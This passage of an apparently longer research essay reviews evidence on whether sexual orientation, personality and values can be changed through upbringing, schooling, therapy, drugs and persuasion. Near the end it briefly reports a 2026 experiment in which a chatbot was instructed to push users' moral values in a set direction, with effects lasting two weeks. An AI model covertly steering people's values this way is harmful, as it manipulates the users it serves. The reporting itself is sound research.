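Upbringing seems to have far more influence over how people understand and express their attractions than over the attractions themselves. In Samoa, some males attracted to men live as *fa'afafine*, a gender category separate from men and women. Their partners are masculine men, and neither has to think of the relationship as homosexual. In Western countries today, most men attracted to men call themselves gay and have relationships with each other.

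### Genes and the rest of the variation

Twin studies address the same question without surgery. Early researchers found gay twins through advertisements and word of mouth. In the median study of this type, 52% of nonheterosexual identical twins had a nonheterosexual co-twin, compared with 17% for fraternal twins. The figure for identical twins is probably too high, because pairs in which both twins are gay are more likely to hear about such a study and agree to join. Seven samples from twin registries or random sampling avoid much of this bias. For these, Bailey and colleagues put the typical figures at 24% for identical twins and 15% for fraternal twins.

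Falconer's formulas need correlations, not percentages. Researchers therefore assume that everyone has some underlying tendency towards same-sex attraction, that this tendency follows a bell curve, and that people above a high threshold, about 4% of the population, are nonheterosexual. On that assumption 24% and 15% correspond to correlations of 0.57 and 0.41, which give:

h² = 2 × (0.57 − 0.41) = 0.32

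c² = 2 × 0.41 − 0.57 = 0.25

e² = 1 − 0.57 = 0.43

About a third of the variation is associated with genetic differences, but this estimate is uncertain because even large registries contain few nonheterosexual twins. If the figure for fraternal twins were 13% instead of 15%, the heritability estimate would rise to roughly 0.4 and the shared-environment estimate would fall below 0.2.

A shared-environment estimate (c²) of 0.25 can reflect the womb as well as upbringing, because twins share both. One of the most consistent findings about male orientation is that each older brother raises a man's odds of being gay by about a third. If a man with no older brothers has a 2% chance, a man with one has a 2.6% chance and a man with four has a 6% chance. Older brothers born to the same mother have this effect even if the boys grow up apart, but stepbrothers and adopted brothers do not. One hypothesis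 is that some mothers develop antibodies to male proteins during pregnancies with boys, and that these antibodies affect the brains of later sons. The effect doesn't come from anything people say to the boys, but it contributes to c² because twin brothers have the same number of older brothers, which makes them more alike.

In twin research, "environment" means everything except genes, including infections and chance events in the womb, so the 0.43 of variation attributed to environment that twins do not share need not be social either. When one identical twin is gay and the other is not, the gay twin usually remembers having been less typical of his or her sex as a child. Whatever made the twins different had therefore probably begun to act by childhood, and it may have done so before birth. A heritability of one third does not mean that the other two thirds are open to persuasion.

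It would also be wrong to conclude that everyone's orientation is settled at birth. Diamond (2016), whose research on sexual fluidity the American Psychological Association cited, argues that science does not support that claim and that the rights of sexual minorities should not rest on it.

*Large-scale GWAS reveals insights into the genetic architecture of same-sex sexual behavior* (Ganna, Verweij and colleagues, 2019) is the largest genetic study of the subject. It combined data on 477,522 people, most from the UK Biobank, a British health database, and the rest customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers compare people with and without a trait at very many places in the genome. Here the trait was ever having had sex with someone of the same sex, which 26,827 people reported.

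Five places in the genome showed clear but tiny associations. At one of them, 4.0% of men with one version of the DNA had had a male partner, compared with 3.6% of men with another. All the common variants combined accounted for between 8% and 25% of the variation. By comparing relatives of different degrees within the UK Biobank, Ganna and colleagues estimated total heritability at 32%, close to the twin figure, though the 95% interval ran from 11% to 54%. Such a gap between the two estimates is common for complex traits, because the method based on common variants misses rare ones. Nobody can use the results to meaningfully predict an individual's behaviour.

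This study measured behaviour, which depends on opportunity and courage as well as desire. Diamond notes in *Mining the Gaps* (2026) that this measure cannot stand in for sexual orientation. Younger people in the UK Biobank were more likely than older ones to report a same-sex partner. Genes do not change that fast, so the difference probably reflects greater freedom to act on an attraction or to admit to it. *Probing the genomic landscape of human sexuality* identifies self-selection as another problem. Almost 19% of the 23andMe participants reported a same-sex partner, compared with about 4% of men and 3% of women in the UK Biobank, probably because people with such experience were more willing to fill in a survey about sexual orientation.

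### What children keep from home

The second premise of the argument holds up well for adult personality. In *Why are children in the same family so different from one another?* (1987), Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels reviewed twin and adoption studies and concluded that growing up together does little to make people alike in traits such as extraversion or anxiousness. Later work has mostly supported them. Twin estimates of c², the share of variation attributed to shared environment, are usually close to zero for these traits, and unrelated children adopted into one family are hardly more similar than strangers.

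Parents can affect their children's personalities without making siblings more alike. A strict father might make one child timid and another defiant, and a twin study would count both effects under e², the nonshared environment. Few parents agree on which traits to encourage, either. Some reward boldness, others reward caution, and most respond to whatever the child already does. But if ordinary parenting could reliably produce a sociable or calm adult, siblings should resemble each other more than they do.

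People get their religious affiliation, like their native language but unlike their personality, largely from the family they grow up in. Brian D'Onofrio and colleagues (1999) studied a large American sample of twins and their relatives and concluded that people acquire their denomination mainly through culture, while genes moderately influence religious attitudes and practice. People raised in Catholic homes tend to call themselves Catholic, but their upbringing has less influence on whether they go to Mass at forty.

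Some of the influence of upbringing on religiousness fades by adulthood. Laura Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked adult male twins how religious they were now and how religious they had been while growing up. The shared environment accounted for 56% of the differences in childhood religiousness and genes for 12%. For current religiousness, the shares were 18% and 44%. Twins may remember their childhoods as more alike than they were, so the true decline in the shared environment's influence could be smaller.

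Political views follow a similar course. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2009) found no sign of genetic influence on the political attitudes of children and adolescents, while family influence built up during the teenage years. Among people in their early twenties who had left home, a sizeable genetic influence appeared and then remained fairly stable through adult life. Party loyalty learned at home seems to last better than opinions learned there. When John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing (2005) analysed American adult twins, the shared environment accounted for about 41% of the variation in party identification and genes for only 14%. For positions on a wide range of political issues, genes mattered more and the home less.

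Kulveit was therefore right about religion and patriotism in small children, and the forum commenter was right about adult character. But the fading weakens Kulveit's comparison a little, because part of what looks like a child's own preference may last only while she lives with the people who taught it.

### Schools and regimes

A state that rewrites all the textbooks could shift a whole generation without changing c², because the new books reach every home at once. Evidence on such shifts has to come from comparing generations, regions or countries.

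Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects of Nazi schooling half a century after the regime fell. Between 1933 and 1945, schools taught racial ideology throughout the curriculum. The official handbook for teaching the Hitler Youth, which young Germans had to join, devoted 45 of its 105 pages to the subject. Voigtländer and Voth used national surveys from 1996 and 2006, in which about 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents answered seven questions about Jews. They counted people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions: whether Jews had too much influence in the world, were partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploited their status as victims.

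After adjusting for education, sex and some other differences, the share of committed antisemites was 5.8 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s than among everyone else, whose share was 3.6%. The gap fell to 3.9 points when Voigtländer and Voth compared the 1930s group only with other people born before 1950, so part of the larger gap reflects the milder views of younger Germans. Averaged over all seven questions, people born in the 1930s scored 0.35 points higher on the seven-point scale (a d of about 0.3).

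It is remarkable that an effect of that size lasted fifty years in a country that had since condemned what those children were taught. But more than nine in ten people born in the 1930s did not count as committed antisemites in the surveys, although some may have hidden their views from the interviewer.

The study cannot isolate schooling from everything else that happened to those children, including bombing, defeat and occupation. The pattern by age also does not quite fit an effect of indoctrination, because men born in the 1920s spent more of their youth under the regime but were no more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that this is because the most fanatical of them volunteered for Waffen-SS units with very high casualties. Fewer men of that age had survived in places with more antisemitic activity, which supports this explanation, and women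 born in the 1920s did show the effect.

Local history made a large difference to how well Nazi teaching worked. Between 1890 and 1912, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme ran in national elections and won more than 40% of the vote in some districts. In the published regression, being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed antisemite by about 4.3 percentage points in districts where these parties had won no votes. Each additional ten percentage points in their vote share added about 4 more, so the effect was nearly twice as large where they had averaged 10%. Nazi teaching worked best on children whose parents and neighbours already partly believed it, but it seems to have had some effect even where they did not.

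By contrast, the numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town did not predict how much its children had changed. Voigtländer and Voth take this as a sign that schools and youth groups mattered more than the media. They could not test that directly, because schools and youth groups reached children everywhere.

The division of Germany after the war provides a second case. In *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln used a long-running survey of German households, which asked in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private individuals should provide for people who were unemployed, ill or old. East Germans favoured the state considerably more than West Germans did, even after the economists allowed for income and other reasons of self-interest. The gap was widest among older people, who had lived longest under communism.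 It narrowed between 1997 and 2002, and at that pace it would take one to two generations to close.

Schooling may have been only a small part of the cause. East Germans had lived in an economy where the state provided jobs, pensions and childcare, and they may have come to expect what they were used to without anyone persuading them. The two populations also differed before Germany was divided. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) showed that the later border was already visible in many social and economic statistics from before the Second World War. About a fifth of the East German population then left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left differed from those who stayed. Some of the gap that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln measured may therefore reflect who lived in East Germany rather than what the regime did to them.

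China's curriculum reform gives the cleanest evidence about the effect of teaching itself. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools, with the stated aim of giving students "a correct worldview". Provinces switched in different years. In each province, the last students to enter before the switch used the old books for all three years, and the next year's entrants used the new ones. For *Curriculum and ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates who had gone to school in 29 provinces.

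Comparing the two groups of entrants within one province would mix the effect of the books with any other difference between students a year apart. Cantoni and colleagues therefore subtracted the difference between the same two years in provinces that had not switched. Suppose that trust in officials, on a five-point scale, rose by 0.3 between consecutive years in a province that changed its books and by 0.1 in provinces that did not; the estimated effect of the books would be 0.2. The method works if the provinces would otherwise have followed the same trend, which they checked by allowing each province its own trend.

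Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They rated China as more democratic, but were warier of unrestrained democracy and of free markets. The government had wanted these changes, and they occurred even though students knew that the state wrote their textbooks for political reasons and could find other views on the internet. The students took the survey in 2013, between one and four years after leaving school, so the effects outlasted the final exam, but how long they lasted after the survey is unknown.

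The textbooks had no statistically significant effect on national identity or on views of ethnic minorities. On the environment, students' views shifted in the direction opposite to what the government intended, perhaps because they saw green policies as a threat to economic growth, which the government also promoted. These failures make it less likely that students were simply repeating approved answers on the other subjects, since they knew the approved answers on these subjects too.

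Only about 19% of Peking University's undergraduates responded, and students who reach an elite university have absorbed their textbooks unusually well, so the effect on other teenagers could be weaker. But the study compared two versions of official teaching, and political education as a whole could have a much larger effect than the difference between them. Changes in behaviour were harder to find. Students who had used the new books put less money into stocks and bonds, which is consistent with distrust of markets, but their political activity did not differ significantly. They had few chances to be politically active, and many had never had a chance to vote.

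## Attempts to change personality

Ordinary parenting seems to have little lasting control over personality, but therapists and coaches have had some success changing it in adults. Personality is a useful comparison with sexual orientation because both are lasting and partly heritable, but deliberate attempts to change them have had different results.

### The five broad traits

English and other languages have thousands of words for personality. When people rate themselves or others on many of these words, the ratings cluster, so that someone who scores high on "organised" tends to score high on "hardworking" too. In the twentieth century psychologists condensed the clusters into five broad traits, known as the Big Five. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, describe them roughly as follows:

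- extraversion: being sociable and assertive, and often feeling positive emotions;
- agreeableness: compassion, respect for others and trust;
- conscientiousness: being organised, productive and responsible;
- neuroticism: a tendency towards anxiety, low mood and volatile emotions, the opposite of emotional stability;
- openness to experience: curiosity, imagination and sensitivity to art.

Everyone falls somewhere on each of the five scales. Ruth, the fictional teacher who worries easily, would score high on neuroticism. The list is only a convenient description, and researchers in other languages and cultures often find different clusters of traits. Most studies use questionnaires in which people rate themselves, although ratings by friends and relatives usually give similar results.

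### Why twin and DNA estimates differ

Vukasović and Bratko (2015), in *Heritability of personality*, combined 62 independent estimates from more than 100,000 people and found an average heritability of 40%. The figure was about the same for men and women and for different models of personality, but it was higher in twin studies (47%) than in studies of other relatives and of adopted children (22%).

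Genes that matter only in combination could explain part of this gap, because they raise twin estimates. Schwaba and colleagues report that identical twins tend to be more than twice as alike in personality as fraternal twins, which is the pattern such genes would produce. The cause could also be social, if fraternal twins describe themselves by contrast with each other ("she's the shy one") and identical twins by their likeness.

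Heritability estimates for personality are lower when based on common DNA variants than when based on twins. The same is true for same-sex behaviour, but the gap is wider for personality. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* reports DNA-based estimates of 4% to 7% for the five traits among people of European ancestry in the Million Veteran Program, a large American database. Schwaba and colleagues, who reviewed studies with up to 1.14 million participants, give a typical DNA-based estimate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 60% from studies of twins and families.

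They think much of the difference comes from the method. The DNA-based calculation misses most rare variants, and because it adds up separate effects, it also misses combinations. Large databases often measure personality with a very short questionnaire or even a single question, and the resulting noise lowers the estimate. Correcting for such problems has considerably narrowed a similar gap for height, but nobody has yet shown how much of the gap for personality it would close.

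The genetic influence seems to be real, although its size is uncertain. Parents give their children both DNA and a home, so even the 10% could reflect upbringing. Comparisons between siblings can test this, because siblings share a home and chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child receives. Genetic differences between siblings predict differences in the Big Five just as well as genetic differences between strangers do.

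### Stability over years and decades

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies that measured the same people's personality traits more than once. Over a gap of just under seven years, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. People's traits relative to those of their peers therefore seem to grow more stable until late middle age.

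*Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022) updated this work with newer studies covering 178,503 people. Stability again rose steeply in early life, but it levelled off in young adulthood, with little sign of a further rise after 25. Several studies have found that stability declines in old age, but others have not (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022, *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*).

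The correlation between people's scores on the same trait at two different times shrinks as the time between them grows. Over ten years it is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared how 1,795 Americans described themselves in high school and 50 years later. The correlation averaged 0.23, or 0.31 after a correction for measurement error. At 0.31, a student more anxious than 84% of her classmates would, on average, be more anxious than about 62% of them 50 years later.

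An even longer study, by Harris and colleagues, found no significant stability over 63 years in 174 people. But teachers had rated the participants at 14, with one question for each characteristic, and at 77 the participants rated themselves or were rated by someone close to them. Damian and colleagues point out that the change of rater could have hidden any stability.

People can also roughly keep their rank on a trait while the group's average changes. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* followed medical students for six years. The correlation between their first and last scores averaged 0.56 across the five traits, which is ordinary for young adults, but their average agreeableness rose by 0.72 of a standard deviation, a large change. Something about training, or about growing older, had made most of the students more agreeable.

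Personality also changes in the general population. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion falls by 0.78 standard deviations, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rises by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. Life satisfaction, which few people would call fixed, falls by 0.51. Yet 887 Americans surveyed for the paper ranked the five traits near the bottom for how much they change over a lifetime, below health, income, loneliness and self-esteem.

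The third premise of the argument, that adults' personality stays fairly stable, therefore holds well over a few years and less well over a lifetime. Conscientiousness changed the most, counting both rises and falls, but by less than 0.03 of a standard deviation in an average year.

### Therapy and coaching

Most of the evidence on deliberate change comes from treatment for depression, anxiety and similar problems. Therapists aimed to relieve the illness, but some researchers also gave patients a personality questionnaire before and after treatment. In 2017 Brent Roberts and colleagues combined 207 such studies, which tracked patients for 24 weeks on average. *Personality Change Through Arts Education*, a review of whether arts teaching can shape character, gives the average change across the Big Five as d = 0.37. If that were a difference between treated and untreated people, the average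 treated person would score higher than about 64% of the untreated group.

*Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* reports that neuroticism fell the most, extraversion rose the next most, and most of the change came early in treatment. A shift of 0.37 in half a year is large, given that average neuroticism falls by only about 0.40 between the ages of 15 and 90. But the figure compares patients with their own earlier scores, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without treatment. Most of the studies also did not assign patients to treatment at random, and journals are more likely to publish successes. The effect of treatment itself is therefore probably smaller.

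*Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known randomised trial of personality change in people who were not patients. The trial recruited 1,523 adults who wanted to change something about their personality. Each chose one trait to increase or decrease, and most wanted to be less neurotic, more conscientious or more extraverted. For three months, a smartphone app called PEACH gave them small tasks, prompts to reflect on their behaviour and a chatbot to talk to. A control group waited one month before starting.

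Participants who used the app changed more than those on the waiting list. By the end of the coaching, people who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of d = 0.52, and people who wanted less reported a decrease of d = 0.58. Friends, relatives and partners who rated them noticed a smaller change in people who had wanted more of a trait (d = 0.35) and no statistically significant change in those who had wanted less (d = 0.22). Many in the second group were trying to become less anxious, which may be harder for others to see than a new habit of talking at parties. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended.

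The control group waited only one month, so the random comparison covers only that month, and the later figures compare participants with their own starting point. The effects are also moderate. If Ruth were more neurotic than 84% of people, a drop of 0.58 of a standard deviation would still leave her more neurotic than about 66% of them.

Newer trials have been small. *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, published in 2025, compared people who used an app and had regular calls with a human coach to people on a waiting list. The participants were healthy older adults and people with multiple sclerosis. Of the 60 who began, 44 remained after 12 weeks. Conscientiousness rose by d = 0.93 in the coached group and did not change in the waiting-list group. An estimate from so few people could easily be far too high, but the trial had a control group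 for the whole period, and its result is in the same direction as the larger trial's.

PEACH's chatbot predates modern language models, and no published trial seems to have tested a modern model as a coach for changing the Big Five traits. The nearest evidence concerns study habits and health. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a 2026 review, found that some purpose-built chatbots improved motivation, reflection and certain behaviours in the short term. It found very little evidence that the benefits lasted or that chatbots did as well as human coaches. AI models have improved quickly, so studies of older chatbots may be a poor guide to how well current models could do the same task.

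### Trait, mood or self-description

A lower score on a neuroticism questionnaire could mean that a person has become less prone to worry, is in a better mood that week, or has come to describe themselves differently. The last possibility is serious in coaching trials, because participants wanted to change, chose the direction of change and spent months working on it. They have reasons to report success, as people in programmes to change sexual orientation did.

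The observers' ratings offer some protection against this, but the observers were close to the participants and may have known what the participants were attempting. Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, used a measure that is harder to distort. They gave 165 adults aged 19 to 78 eight weeks of group training in handling stress and dealing with other people, and followed them for a year. Besides completing questionnaires, participants took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly they sort words. The theory is that people respond faster when they already link two ideas, such as "me" and "calm".

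Participants became more emotionally stable and more extraverted on the questionnaires, but only extraversion changed on the sorting test. People may learn to see themselves as calmer before their automatic associations change, or the questionnaires may exaggerate the change in emotional stability. The sorting test is an imperfect measure of personality, so we can't tell from its result which explanation is right. The training worked about equally well for older and younger adults, which fits the finding that personality hardly becomes more stable after 25, but the age comparison did not use the trial's control group.

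An antidepressant trial gives a better test of whether the questionnaires only track mood. *Personality change during depression treatment* (Tang and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial that randomly assigned 240 patients with moderate to severe depression to the drug paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy, a talking treatment that teaches people to question their negative thoughts. Among patients on the placebo, depression fell by 1.2 standard deviations. If neuroticism scores only reflected mood, they should have fallen a great deal too, but they fell by only 0.18 standard deviations, and extraversion hardly changed. The questionnaires must therefore measure something more lasting than current mood.

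Patients who had cognitive therapy changed more in both traits than patients on the placebo. But once Tang and colleagues adjusted for how much each patient's depression had improved, the therapy's advantage on neuroticism was no longer statistically significant. With only 60 patients in each of those two groups, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Still, part of therapy's effect on neuroticism may be recovery from depression rather than a change in the underlying disposition. This explanation fits Küchler's participants less well, because the researchers had screened out anyone with marked depression or anxiety.

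All these results come from people who cooperated. Patients wanted to feel better, and app users wanted to change their personalities slightly. The trials show what communication can do with a willing person over weeks or months, but they provide no evidence that anyone could make an unwilling person more trusting or less careful. An AI trying to make such a change would first have to give the person a reason to want it.

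### Drugs as a comparison

Although drugs are not a form of persuasion, their effects show whether adult traits can change and provide a benchmark for what talking achieves. In the trial by Tang and colleagues, patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion, as placebo patients whose depression had improved to the same degree. These ratios are large partly because the placebo patients changed little. The drug's effect on both traits remained after the researchers adjusted for improvement in depression. America's National Institute of Mental Health, in *Effects on personality may be mechanism of antidepressant effectiveness*, commented that the drug might relieve depression by altering personality directly, or might act on a third factor behind both.

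By contrast, *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* tested a related antidepressant on healthy people with a depressed parent, sibling or child, and found no major direct effect on neuroticism. These volunteers had low to medium neuroticism from the start, so they had less room to improve than depressed patients.

The evidence on psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms, follows a similar pattern. In *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*, patients whose depression had resisted other treatment were less neurotic and more extraverted three months after taking the drug, but the study had no control group. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* compared psilocybin with an antidepressant in depressed patients and found lower neuroticism in both groups after six weeks. The changes in neuroticism lasted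 six months, according to *Catalyst for change*, a review of psilocybin research, and the two treatments did not differ significantly in their effects on personality. The trial had no placebo-only group, so some of the change may be recovery that would have happened without treatment.

Early studies of healthy volunteers raised hopes that a single strong dose of a psychedelic could make people more open to experience for a year or more, but later studies have mostly not found this effect. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* describes a placebo-controlled trial that found no significant change in openness one month after psilocybin, although an earlier study by the same group, without a placebo, had found an increase after six months. In a 2026 trial, *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, neither a 10 mg nor a 25 mg dose changed any of the five personality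 traits meaningfully more than a placebo did after eight or 85 days. If personality were easy to change chemically and hard to change only by talking, a powerful drug should have produced clearer results.

### Personality and orientation compared

Heritability does not seem to determine how well a trait resists deliberate change. Twin studies attribute about a third of the variation in sexual orientation to genes, and somewhat more of the variation in personality, yet personality appears easier to change. After three months of coaching by a simple chatbot, people reported changes of about half a standard deviation in the traits they had chosen to work on. Lefevor and colleagues followed Latter-day Saints who were trying to change their same-sex attraction for two years and found no change attributable to their efforts. Both groups wanted to change, so motivation cannot explain the difference.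 The studies measured different things over different periods, and the coaching figure may be inflated, but ratings by friends and relatives make it unlikely that the whole effect is wishful thinking.

The failure of conversion therapy is therefore a poor guide to other heritable traits. Personality can change, though mostly slowly and by moderate amounts. None of these trials produced an average change large enough to turn a very anxious person into a carefree one.

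## Attempts to change values and moral judgements

The personality trials relied on people who wanted to change. Far fewer people want different values, because a value is by definition something its owner thinks worth pursuing. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) attributes the stability of values partly to people being mostly satisfied with the ones they have. Attempts to change values therefore resemble what a persuader would do more closely than therapy does, because the person has not asked for the change.

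### The circle of values

Most recent research on values uses a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It lists ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, in four groups:

- openness to change: independence of thought and action, and excitement;
- self-transcendence: the welfare of friends and family, and of all people and nature;
- conservation: security, conformity and tradition;
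- self-enhancement: achievement and power.

The tenth value, pleasure, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. So Ruth, the fictional teacher who puts security first, probably cares less than most people about novelty and excitement. Schwartz also divides the circle in half. Openness to change and self-enhancement have a "personal focus" on a person's own interests, while conservation and self-transcendence have a "social focus" on relations with others. According to *A value-based model of job performance*, researchers have tested the theory on hundreds of samples in 82 countries.

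The usual questionnaire describes people with different values, and respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Nearly everyone approves of nearly all the values, so the differences between a respondent's ratings matter more than the ratings themselves. Researchers therefore subtract each respondent's average from their individual ratings. If Ruth rates security 5 and averages 4 across all the values, her score for security is +1. If her brother also rates it 5 but averages 5, his score is 0.

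### Genes and stability

Researchers have done less twin research on values than on personality, and much of it concerns children. Knafo and Spinath carried out the first such study of children, with 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam studied 174 Israeli pairs aged seven in *Values in Middle Childhood*, and cite several earlier studies that suggest a genetic contribution. Among 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11, children resembled their parents in values mainly because of shared genes. The largest influences on the children's priorities were ones that family members do not share. As with adult personality, there was no sign that parents had made their children's values more like their own except through DNA.

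For adults, the best-studied trait of this kind is conservatism, which researchers measure by asking for views on many social and political topics. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites heritability estimates of 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women from a large American study of twins and their relatives, and 0.56 from twins who grew up apart. These figures are only a rough guide to the heritability of Schwartz's values, because they describe political attitudes. Some evidence also comes from DNA. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, scored people on the genetic variants associated with neuroticism. The score's association with each value rose and fell smoothly around Schwartz's circle, so some of the same genes probably affect both neuroticism and values.

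Values are at least as stable as personality. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people aged 20 to 28 at the start. The correlation between their earlier and later scores averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, the correlations for teenagers ranged from 0.30 to 0.56 over three years. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, found high stability over three years in 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75, except that women's conservation values became less stable after 50.

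### Changes of mind that last

A correlation below 1 does not show whether people have changed for good or only answered differently that day. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, separated the two by using people who had answered the same questions three times over four years. Suppose that Ruth agrees with a statement in 2008 and disagrees in 2010. If she has really changed her mind, she will probably disagree again in 2012. If she has a settled view and sometimes departs from it, her 2008 answer is as good a guide to her 2012 answer as the one from 2010. Kiley and Vaisey put this into an equation, in which y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the three answers:

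expected y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. The weight φ shows how much more the second answer matters than the first. If everyone has a settled view, φ is 0.5. The more people change their minds for good, the closer φ gets to 1.

They applied the equation to 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour collected between 2006 and 2014 by the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these were all temporary departures from a settled view, about half, or 129, should have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample,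 are the only sign of lasting change, and most of the other questions showed less.

About 40% of the measures showed no lasting change, and no more than 5% of people seem to have changed for good on any single measure. Age clearly made a difference on 22 measures, most of which showed more lasting change in people aged 30 or under. Researchers later applied a different statistical model to more than 500 of the survey's questions and found even stronger evidence that adults' views are settled.

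The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, on which opinion changed lastingly, and not only among the young. In those years leading Democrats, including President Obama, came out in favour of same-sex marriage, and some Republicans followed. Party allegiance also changed more lastingly than most attitudes. Adults can evidently revise a settled view when an issue is prominent for years and the people they listen to change sides.

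The method also misses some change. If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, α absorbs the shift. Careless answers look the same as temporary changes, which makes views seem more settled than they are. Four years is also a short period, and *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from much longer surveys that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. Like the personality surveys, the General Social Survey mostly followed people whom nobody was trying to change.

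### Rokeach and the laboratory experiments

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach made the best-known early attempts to change people's values. In the late 1960s he asked students to rank 18 values, including freedom and equality. He then showed some of them that their fellow students had ranked freedom far above equality, and suggested that those students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also told them that supporters of civil rights demonstrations ranked equality higher. Rokeach called the method self-confrontation. A student who thinks of himself as fair-minded but has ranked equality near the bottom becomes dissatisfied with himself, and can relieve this by moving equality up. More than a year later, the students who had been shown the rankings still ranked equality higher than a control group did. They were also more likely to respond when the NAACP,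 a civil rights organisation, sent them a letter inviting them to join.

*The great American values test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984) describes a 1979 experiment in which Rokeach and his colleagues tried the same thing on television. The main local stations in one part of Washington State showed a half-hour programme that invited viewers to examine how they ranked equality, freedom and the beauty of nature, while a nearby city did not receive it. Residents of both places later got letters asking for donations to groups that worked against racism and sexism and for the environment. People who had watched the programme without interruption gave considerably more than non-viewers. Donations are better evidence than a questionnaire, since they cost money and the donors did not know that the letters were part of an experiment. But viewers chose to watch, and those who sat through a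 programme about equality may have been more generous to begin with. Matching them with similar non-viewers can only partly correct for this.

Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 later experiments, published between 1998 and 2019, that tried to change the importance of Schwartz's values. Gregory Maio and colleagues (2009) adapted self-confrontation for four groups of British students. Each group saw an invented ranking in which their peers had put a different part of the circle first, and wrote about why those peers might hold such values. The promoted values became more important to the students, and those on the opposite side of the circle became less important. *The structure of intraindividual value change* found the same pattern outside experiments, in four long-term studies. When one value became more important to someone, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell. A persuader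 who wanted people to care less about tradition might therefore do better to praise independence than to attack tradition.

Other experimenters asked students why their values mattered. Maio and James Olson (1998) suspected that most people hold values such as helpfulness and equality without ever having had to defend them. Thinking about the reasons for these values was enough to change how highly students rated them. Values that people have never had to defend may also be easy to attack. After students read a message against equality in a study by Kevin Blankenship and Duane Wegener (2012), they favoured equality less and were less sure of their view. But practice in defending a value can protect it. In experiments by Mark Bernard and colleagues (2003), after reading an attack on equality, students who had first worked through arguments about it valued equality more than students who had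 not (d = 0.57).

The effects across the 25 experiments were mostly small to medium, and few of the researchers checked whether they lasted. Sharon Arieli and colleagues (2014) had Israeli students spend 30 minutes reading about the benefits of helping others, recalling times when they had helped, and writing an essay to persuade someone else. Concern for others rose by d = 0.53 immediately, and in another group the difference was d = 0.43 after four weeks. Both groups had fewer than 60 students. In a Japanese experiment by Hirose, people imagined how it would feel to live up to each of their values. Many values rose in importance at first, but only three were still higher three months later.

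Researchers have thus repeatedly produced immediate changes in reported priorities, using several methods in several countries, and have more than once found the fall in opposing values that Schwartz's theory predicts. There is much less evidence of lasting change. Most participants were students, and journals tend not to publish failed experiments. More than half the experiments tried to make people care more about others, which most people like to say they do. Students who have just written an essay praising kindness can also guess what answer the experimenter hopes for.

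### Two experiments with chatbots

Two experiments published in 2026 tested whether a short conversation with an AI model could have similar effects. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), the model helped people think without recommending anything, and the effect had nearly disappeared by the next task. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the model was told to push people in a particular direction, and the effect was still there two weeks later.

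| | Rahman and colleagues | Teng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
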